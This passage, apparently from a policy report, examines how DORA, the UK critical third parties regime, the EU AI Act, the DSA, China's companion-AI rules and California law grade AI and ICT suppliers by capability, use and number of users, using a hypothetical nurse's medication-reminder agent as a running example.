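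On 18 November 2025, the authorities published their first list, which named 19 suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as a mix of large cloud companies, data-center operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists.

| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
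| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications and data centers | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, but a supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can tell financial companies to stop using the supplier. This threat is weakest against the suppliers that are hardest to replace, because cutting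 them off could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report another concern, that regulators may have limited control over American cloud providers even though the list names some of their EU subsidiaries. According to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. Even perfect oversight of suppliers would therefore not prevent most failures.

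The registers also have gaps. An employee who builds an agent with a personal account creates no contract for the bank to record, and neither does a programmer who adds free, open-source code. Shared suppliers can be hard to identify even when every contract is recorded. Suppose 50 banks buy fraud-detection software from ten companies, and all ten use the same AI model. The banks' registers should include important subcontractors, but the authorities would find the common model only if all ten companies had disclosed it and the banks had recorded it consistently.

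### The British regime for critical third parties

In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority recommend suppliers to it. The Treasury expects each case to take about six months, according to its *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* reports that this includes three months for the supplier to respond.

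Parliament created the UK regime for critical third parties in 2023, but regulators did not begin overseeing the first suppliers until 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names those suppliers as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology (Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3), according to Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Five of the nine groups are also on the EU list.

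The regime exists because of the risk of common-cause failure. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, who warned that one failure can spread through the financial system when thousands of firms use the same supplier. Form3 has tried to reduce this risk by running its own service on several cloud providers at once.

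British oversight of a supplier applies mainly to those of its services that matter to the whole financial system. For each of these services, the supplier must map the staff, technology and subcontractors behind it, test how the service would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents. This mapping helps to uncover hidden dependencies, but only those of suppliers the authorities have already identified.

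Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models, but in Britain, designating a cloud company does not automatically put its AI models under oversight. Financial firms already use third-party AI in important work. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found it in 53% of "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If many of those systems use the same few models, a model developer could eventually meet the DORA criteria and join the EU list.

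### AI in power, water and transport

The United States has no equivalent of these lists for AI suppliers. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI now supports government, defense and much of the economy, but that the government has not formally recognized the AI sector as critical infrastructure. As a result, the sector lacks the arrangements that recognized sectors have for sharing information, mapping important assets and setting protection standards.

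*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. They increasingly use AI to manage the electricity grid, keep transport safe and protect communications networks. AI in turn needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure in AI could affect infrastructure, and vice versa. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails.

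The paper draws on a year of research and on experience with earlier technologies. Its main precedent is utilities' decision in the 1990s to connect their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. Earlier work by the same authors, from January 2024, covered the risks of relying on a few cloud companies, and several large outages have happened since. These precedents are good evidence that security is harder to add after people have come to depend on a technology, but weaker evidence of how often AI itself will fail.

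Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations use established methods for introducing technology safely when they bring AI into critical infrastructure. They recommend doing so now, while companies are still building and changes are relatively cheap. Timing also matters under the 1/N rule, because money spent on safety before an agent spreads protects everyone who later depends on it.

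To show why infrastructure needs special care, they contrast a bank, where a failed AI model might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed control system might cut off power or water. The contrast is fair for one model at one bank, but DORA and the British regime exist because many banks can fail together. If a shared model blocked legitimate payments at all of them, people might be unable to buy food.

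In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping the systems that make AI possible and stress-testing them so that one failure does not spread. He notes that recent disruptions have shown how poorly people understand the extent of the consequences. Kolasky works for Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk software and could benefit from such a requirement, but the wind farm and fraud-detection examples show why the mapping is needed.

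In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, use it only where there is a good reason, test it, keep it under clear governance, and preserve human oversight and a safe way to shut it down. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

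The December principles are voluntary and have no tiers. The advice is the same for a village pumping station and a large city's utility, although the city utility can afford far more testing and far more people depend on it.

### Applying these methods to the nurse's agent

No regulator applies these thresholds to a nurse's medication reminders, but the methods behind them could be adapted. The 1,000-bed limit in the table is an invented counterpart to NERC's megawatt thresholds.

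| Method | First nurse | Ward of 40 nurses | Group of 6,000 nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, as in IEC 61508 | Serious harm to one patient | The same, or harm to several if every copy stops | The same, or harm to many if every copy stops |
| Service size, as in NERC's standards | 6 patients, below the limit | 30 beds, below the limit | 4,500 beds, above the limit |
| Share of users, as in NIS2 | Report when 1 nurse has trouble for over an hour | Report when 3 nurses do | Report when 301 nurses do |
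| Reliance, as in DORA | No contract on record | Probably no contract on record | The model supplier appears if the group pays for the model |

Under IEC 61508, the agent would be a high-demand system. If a nurse gives 50 doses in a ten-hour shift and the agent misses one reminder in 10,000, it fails 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is 50 times the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level. But the standard allows a person to be part of a safety system, and the nurse catches 95% of the misses. If the agent's failure rate fell to one in 30,000, the rate the earlier formula gave for the hospital group, the agent and nurse together would miss a dose about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, just within SIL 1. If nurses got out of practice and caught only 80%, the rate would rise to 3 × 10⁻⁵, too high for SIL 1.

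This result is the same for one nurse and for 6,000, because it concerns one missed dose. The number of nurses matters only if the analyst lists a faulty update that stops every copy as a separate hazard, which might call for a higher level. An analyst who studied the agent when one nurse used it would have had no reason to list that hazard, so someone would have to repeat the analysis as more nurses started using the agent.

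A limit on the number of beds would be easier to apply, and NERC's way of counting would give the hospital group a reason to divide the system. If the group released each update to no more than 900 beds at a time and waited to see whether it worked, none of its own updates could affect 1,000 beds at once. The supplier could still replace the model for all 4,500 beds on the same day, unless the group's contract let it delay the change.

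Under a version of DORA for health care, regulators would probably find the model supplier long before they found the agent. If hundreds of hospitals used the same model, its supplier would appear in hundreds of registers, and regulators could ask how it tested updates. The registers would not include the agent's instructions or its connection to the medication chart, because the nurse made those herself. If she had forgotten to tell the agent what to do when two patients have the same surname, even close oversight of the supplier would not reveal the mistake.

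## The EU AI Act: rules based on use and on capability

The EU's AI Act treats the model inside the nurse's agent separately from the agent itself. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. They turn it into an AI system by adding, for instance, a user interface and tools. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary by its research service, the law grades systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. In practice, a system's risk level depends on its use. Several parts of the law refer to the number of people affected, but that number never automatically moves a system or model to a higher tier.

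### Four levels for AI systems

| Level | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, grading exams | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight, an assessment before release |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal | Most other software | None |

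An estimate from the time of the original proposal, which the European Commission still cites, put 85% of systems in the lowest level.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first concerns lifts, toys, medical devices and other products that already have their own EU safety laws, which are listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product.

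The other high-risk category covers uses listed in Annex III, which are grouped into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex lists particular uses within each area, so not every AI system in a school or police station is high-risk.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the law as it now stands. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating "critical digital infrastructure", "road traffic" and "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". Unlike NERC's grid standards, the entry has no minimum size, so a safety component for a village's water supply is in the same tier as one for a capital city's.

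A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or is one whose failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the term to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules a water company's repair crews to save fuel would normally be outside the definition, but not if a scheduling error could leave a chlorine leak unattended. This test is close to dependency depth because it is based on what happens to people when the system fails, but it applies regardless of how many people are affected.

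The list classifies two of the earlier examples sensibly. The dispatch agent is high-risk even with only three users, because dispatching emergency services is an Annex III use, while the recipe agent is not high-risk even with two million users. A fixed list works less well for the purchasing agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario. Buying supplies is not on the list, so the agent stays out of the high-risk tier however many people and other agents come to rely on it.

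### Exemptions and duties

An Annex III system can escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under their own name, can claim this exemption for a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing human review
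- prepares material for someone else's assessment

A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict how well someone will work. Having few users is not a ground for exemption.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life and test it against thresholds the provider sets beforehand. The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose, but the Act gives no figures. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, without specifying whether injuring ten people is more severe than injuring one. A provider could follow the 1/N rule and set a stricter threshold for a hospital group than for a ward, but the Act does not clearly require this.

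Some duties are lighter for smaller companies, which may use simplified documentation. The 2026 amendments extended several of these concessions to companies that have just outgrown the "small and medium-sized" category. But these size categories are based on a company's staff and finances, and a company with 20 employees can have ten million users.

### Models trained with more than 10^25 operations

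Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to get this label.

The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. For most language models, engineers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

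training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text used to train it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but the extra duties apply in the meantime. Good safeguards generally don't support this argument because, as the Commission explains, they may make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents that risk.

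The extra duties are to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

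Second, the Commission can designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Without such a decision, a provider has only the basic duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, even if 12 million people use it, but has the extra duties for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25, even if it has only 12 customers.

The Commission justifies the compute threshold partly on the ground that so much training suggests a model could have a large effect on the European market. But compute is a poor proxy for reach, because smaller models are cheaper to run and therefore attractive for products with very many users.

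### Where the Act considers numbers and dependence

Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, is the part of the Act closest to grading AI systems by how many people depend on them. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider how widely people use AI for that purpose or are likely to, and whether any harm could affect many people. It must also consider how far those people depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out, and how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed. These criteria are close to dependency breadth, depth and substitutability.

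However, they apply to a kind of use, not to one system. If the Commission added medication reminders to the list, every agent that gives them would become high-risk, even one with a single user. The new use must also fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Reminders in a hospital might fit under essential services, but that is debatable, and adding a new area would take new legislation. The Commission reviews the list once a year, and a popular agent can gain millions of users in less time.

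Public bodies and some private companies must also assess how an Annex III system will affect people's rights before they first use it. They must describe how often they will use the system and which categories of people it will probably affect, but not how many people. They must update the assessment when these details change. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment, although more people can depend on them than on almost any other system.

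The Act is inconsistent about how a model's reach counts towards systemic risk. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm. Under this definition, a widely used model with ordinary capabilities would not present systemic risk. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give reach more weight. Under Recital 110, systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 treats them as alternatives, so a model presents systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the market due to its reach.

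### Ten thousand business users

Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to designate a model. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance and autonomy, including the tools it can use. The sixth is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes that it does once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

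Crossing 10,000 business users settles only one of the seven criteria. The Commission must still weigh all seven, conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and issue a decision before the extra duties apply. The provider does not have to notify anyone on reaching 10,000, so the Commission would have to find out for itself. By contrast, a model that crosses 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the legal condition for systemic risk, so the extra duties follow without a Commission decision.

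It is also uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111 supports reading impact as a separate ground. A provider could object that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and that a recital, which is not binding, cannot change a definition in a binding article. This is a serious objection, although accepting it would give the words "or an impact" little effect. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

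As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model on this ground, though its Joint Research Centre has studied how reach could serve as a criterion. The Commission did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

The number of business users is a poor measure of how many people depend on a model. If the hospital group signed one contract for the model, it would presumably count as one business user, even though 4,500 patients depend on it. If the 6,000 nurses used personal accounts instead, they might not count as business users.

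### Agents under both sets of rules

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply. It also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools could determine whether it designates the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

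A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Many agents have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly if its capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Capability therefore also affects the tier of a general-purpose agent, because an agent that can do more has more uses for its provider to rule out.

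The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines also cover linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. An employer could not avoid the high-risk tier by having one agent read job applications, a second score them and a third send the rejections. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy.

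### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system in its work. Deployers of high-risk systems have some duties, such as following the instructions, assigning trained people to oversee the system and keeping its logs. Providers have many more. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
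- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these matters most for agents, because a few sentences of instructions can give an agent a new purpose. Suppose a hospital buys an AI office assistant that its maker sells for drafting letters and booking rooms. If the personnel department then tells it to rank job applicants, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do the risk management, testing and documentation itself.

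Normally the original maker must provide documents and technical access and disclose known weaknesses. It doesn't have to if it clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital could then be fully responsible for an agent whose inner workings it cannot examine.

The European Commission considers a company that modifies the model itself to be the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. It suggests a cutoff of one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than a hospital would need to adapt a model to its medication charts.

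The Commission also treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. If the nurse's supplier switches her agent to a newer version from the same run, the agent is still legally using the same model.

### Growth without a change of purpose

More users alone do not move an AI system to a higher tier. A "substantial modification" is a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Adding 5,999 nurses as users changes neither the agent's code nor its instructions. For a model, more users can strengthen the case for designation, but the Commission still has to decide.

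A provider could get around this by stating a limit on how widely its system may be used. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documents. If the documents for a high-risk agent limited it to one ward, running it on 150 wards would arguably change its purpose and require a new assessment. But the Act does not require such a limit, and a provider that hopes to grow has little reason to set one.

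Providers in the high-risk tier have to keep reviewing risks using data collected after release, so growth should at least affect their work. If their user numbers rose a hundredfold, a regulator could reasonably ask what they did in response. An agent outside that tier could grow just as fast without its provider having to do such a review.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for products covered by Annex I. Parliament gave the amendments final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

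| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's powers to enforce the duties for models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
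| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products covered by Annex I |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only provided more time.

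The new dates matter because a high-risk system already on the market or in use when its duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose that in November 2027 a company launches an agent that screens job applicants, with ten customers, and by 2031 the agent screens 20 million people a year. If the design is the same and the later copies count as the same system, the company still has no high-risk duties. A competitor that launched in January 2028 would have had them from its first customer. Adding customers would not count as a significant change of design, though putting a new model inside the agent might.

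### Classifying the nurse's agent

The nurse's agent is probably a Class IIa or IIb medical device in the EU, so it would normally meet Article 6's conditions for regulated products. It would then be high-risk even if only one nurse used it.

A hospital that makes a device for its own patients under the in-house exemption for medical devices does not need a notified body. The agent would then probably no longer meet the condition about outside assessment, so it would not be high-risk as a product.

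| | First nurse | Ward of 40 nurses | Group of 6,000 nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the in-house exemption | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| With the in-house exemption | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk within one legal entity |
| If managers use it to rate nurses | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Extra duties for the model's supplier | If training took over 10^25 operations | The same | The same |

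A hospital that does not know about the first nurse's agent will not have prepared the paperwork the exemption requires. On a strict reading, her unofficial agent is therefore high-risk, but the same agent with the right paperwork is not, even if 6,000 nurses use it. The exempt agent could spread from 30 beds to 4,500 without changing tier. It would become high-risk only if the group lost the exemption, for instance by giving a copy to an independent clinic.

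Annex III could also apply if the agent were put to another use. Its logs show how often each nurse needed a second reminder. A ward manager with 40 nurses might use them to compare staff, and evaluating workers' performance is an Annex III use. The exemption for narrow tasks would not apply, because scoring individual nurses is probably profiling. A manager is more likely to think of this when the whole ward uses the agent, so adding users can indirectly move the agent to a higher tier, although using the logs to rate just two nurses would also move it there.

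If the agent is already in use on 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties for medical devices would apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A public hospital might have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

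## Laws triggered by user numbers, and how users are counted

A law that depends on user numbers has to define a user. One person may try a chatbot once and never return, another may use it every hour from two accounts, and a third may use the same model through another company's app without knowing it. The EU AI Act lists the number of end-users among the criteria for designating a model but doesn't explain how to count them. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a way to count them.

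### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send the model requests. Reading an AI-written article does not count, nor does having your email pass through an AI spam filter. Counting such indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, which would make the number useless to a regulator.

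Their basic measure is the number of users who send more than N requests to a model within a time T. They suggest a month for T. N should be higher than one, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The choice of N can greatly change the count. Suppose that in one month ten million people send a single request, four million send between two and ten, and one million send more. The model has five million users if N is one, but only one million if N is ten.

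If a service doesn't require registration, its provider would count internet addresses instead. This is less accurate, because one person can use several addresses.

Only the companies that offer a model have these figures, so Röttger and colleagues looked for public substitutes and rejected them all. The number of downloads does not show how many people use a model in a given month, how many of them live in the EU, or when they stop. There is also no download count for models that developers keep on their own servers. Mentions on social media are easy to manipulate. People surveyed may know they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them, and a regulator would have to question a large sample again every month or so.

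The count is least reliable for models that people reach through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. A company that builds an app for 100,000 people may appear to the model's supplier as a single API user. The authors propose that the app's provider report its own users and that the regulator add them to the API figure. This would count some people twice, but the authors expect the effect to be negligible.

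This solution works better for chatbots than for agents, because nobody would report the people who depend on an agent but don't log in to it. If the hospital group ran every copy of the nurse's agent through one account, the model's supplier would count one user and the group would report 6,000, but neither would count the patients.

Röttger and colleagues also leave out the risks of using a model in critical settings such as health care, infrastructure and finance, which they treat as a separate meaning of reach. Their method therefore counts users rather than people who depend on the model, and it ignores how much each person would lose if the model failed.

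### Two thresholds

The study proposes one threshold for reporting and another for action. Companies above the reporting threshold would have to send the regulator monthly figures. This threshold is expected to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The study bases it on users instead of revenue or staff because a small company can have a very large number of users.

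The regulator would then add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a second threshold, probably in the millions. If the total exceeded that threshold, the model's reach would count as a factor in deciding whether it poses systemic risk. Nobody yet knows how users are spread across models, so the authors suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They don't address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

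The second threshold could be harder to apply when a provider offers several versions of a model. Suppose ten million people use four versions, 2.5 million each, and the threshold is three million. If each version counts as a separate model, none of them reaches it. The Commission treats all versions from one large training run as the same model, so all ten million users would be counted together.

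### The risks of being widely used

Röttger and colleagues argue that wide use creates risks of its own, mainly through bias. A chatbot that leans slightly against a policy, or repeats a stereotype in the stories it writes, has little effect on any one person, but across millions of users these effects can add up to a change in public opinion. This can happen even if the model isn't especially capable and nobody misuses it.

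The authors consider these risks less severe than those from the most capable models, because they think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harm is "almost certainly" happening already, since so many people use these models. They support this with examples, not measurements of changed opinions, so the claim is more a reasonable expectation than a finding.

The study's judgment about severity holds only for the gradual harm it covers. A faulty update that stopped medication reminders in every hospital in a country would do sudden, serious damage, even if the model were years behind the most advanced ones. That case falls outside the study because it involves health care.

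The study also mentions drawbacks of rules based on reach. They would apply to more companies and could distract regulators from the most dangerous capabilities. Some of the duties for models with systemic risk, such as protecting a model from theft, would do little to reduce bias.

### Users, accounts and revenue

Existing laws use simpler measures of size.

| Law | What it measures | Threshold | Main duties above it |
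|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Registered or monthly active users | 1 million registered or 100,000 active | Carry out a new safety assessment |
| California AI Transparency Act, until 30 September 2026 | Monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million | Label AI-made images, video and audio, offer a detection tool |
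| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer's annual revenue | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. All of them have some duties, and those above a threshold of 45 million EU users take on more once the Commission designates them as "very large". The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

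### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content and the risks that its service and algorithms pose to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

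The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before it releases any function likely to have a critical effect on these risks. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, set up an internal compliance team and give approved researchers access to data.

The figure of 159.1 million covers only users of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's EU user base, and that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should also cover the chat function, as a "related system", but that question is still open.

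OpenAI's figures had been above the threshold for some time.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated the service more than ten months later. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told members of the European Parliament she aimed to finish the designation by the end of March, as Stieffatre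 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*.

The delay was mainly over whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". The number of users was well over twice the threshold, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called that part of the case unambiguous. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued that ChatGPT was a mixture of a search engine and a platform. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine partly because it can search the web.

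Averaging over six months adds a delay that is easy to overlook. If a service grows steadily by a factor of r every six months, then

six-month average = current monthly users × (1 − 1/r) / ln r

ChatGPT's average number of monthly users grew by a factor of 2.9 between the periods ending in March and September 2025. At that growth rate, the average is about 61% of the current number, so a service whose average has just reached 45 million already has about 73 million monthly users. If growth was steady, ChatGPT search passed 45 million monthly users around January 2025, about 19 months before its designation and two years before its new duties begin.

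### A second safety assessment in China

China's rules apply to AI services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Five government agencies adopted the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. A provider must assess its service's safety and send a report to the provincial authorities when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It must also do so before launch, after a major change in technology, and when the service could threaten national security or the public interest. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) gives the same user thresholds for the final text.

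Every provider must do an assessment before launch and another on reaching the threshold, so growth alone creates new safety work. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for AI systems.

The assessment covers the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, and how the provider identifies and helps people in a crisis. Providers must also match their content controls and staff to the size of the service. This duty is closer to engineering than most DSA duties, and it increases gradually instead of at a single threshold.

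The rules also address how deeply people depend on a service. They prohibit designs that induce emotional dependence and require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must normally warn users before closing a service, however few it has.

The two ways of counting can give odd results. A service with a million registered accounts needs a new assessment even if only 5,000 people still use it, while one with 900,000 accounts and 90,000 active users doesn't. The rules also exclude customer service and work assistants, so they would not cover the nurse's agent even if 100,000 nurses used it.

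These rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a company of this size. It probably matters more that app stores must check that a provider has done its assessment before they list its service, and that the authorities can order the provider to stop offering it.

### California drops its threshold

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applied to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers' main duties were to embed a hidden label in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for detecting content made with their system.

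The user threshold lasted 59 days. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which removed it immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. According to the text published by CalMatters, a separate threshold of two million monthly users remains for large social networks, search engines and similar platforms that distribute content.

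A user threshold suited the Act badly, partly because of the harms the Act addresses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes students who made fake nude images of their classmates, and a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake. The damage from a fake depends on who sees and believes it, and a tool with 500 users can produce one that deceives millions of people.

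A threshold can also spare small companies a fixed cost. The new law instead lets a provider send its users to a qualifying tool run by someone else, so a small company no longer has to build its own, and many providers can share the cost of one tool.

### Revenue as a measure of size

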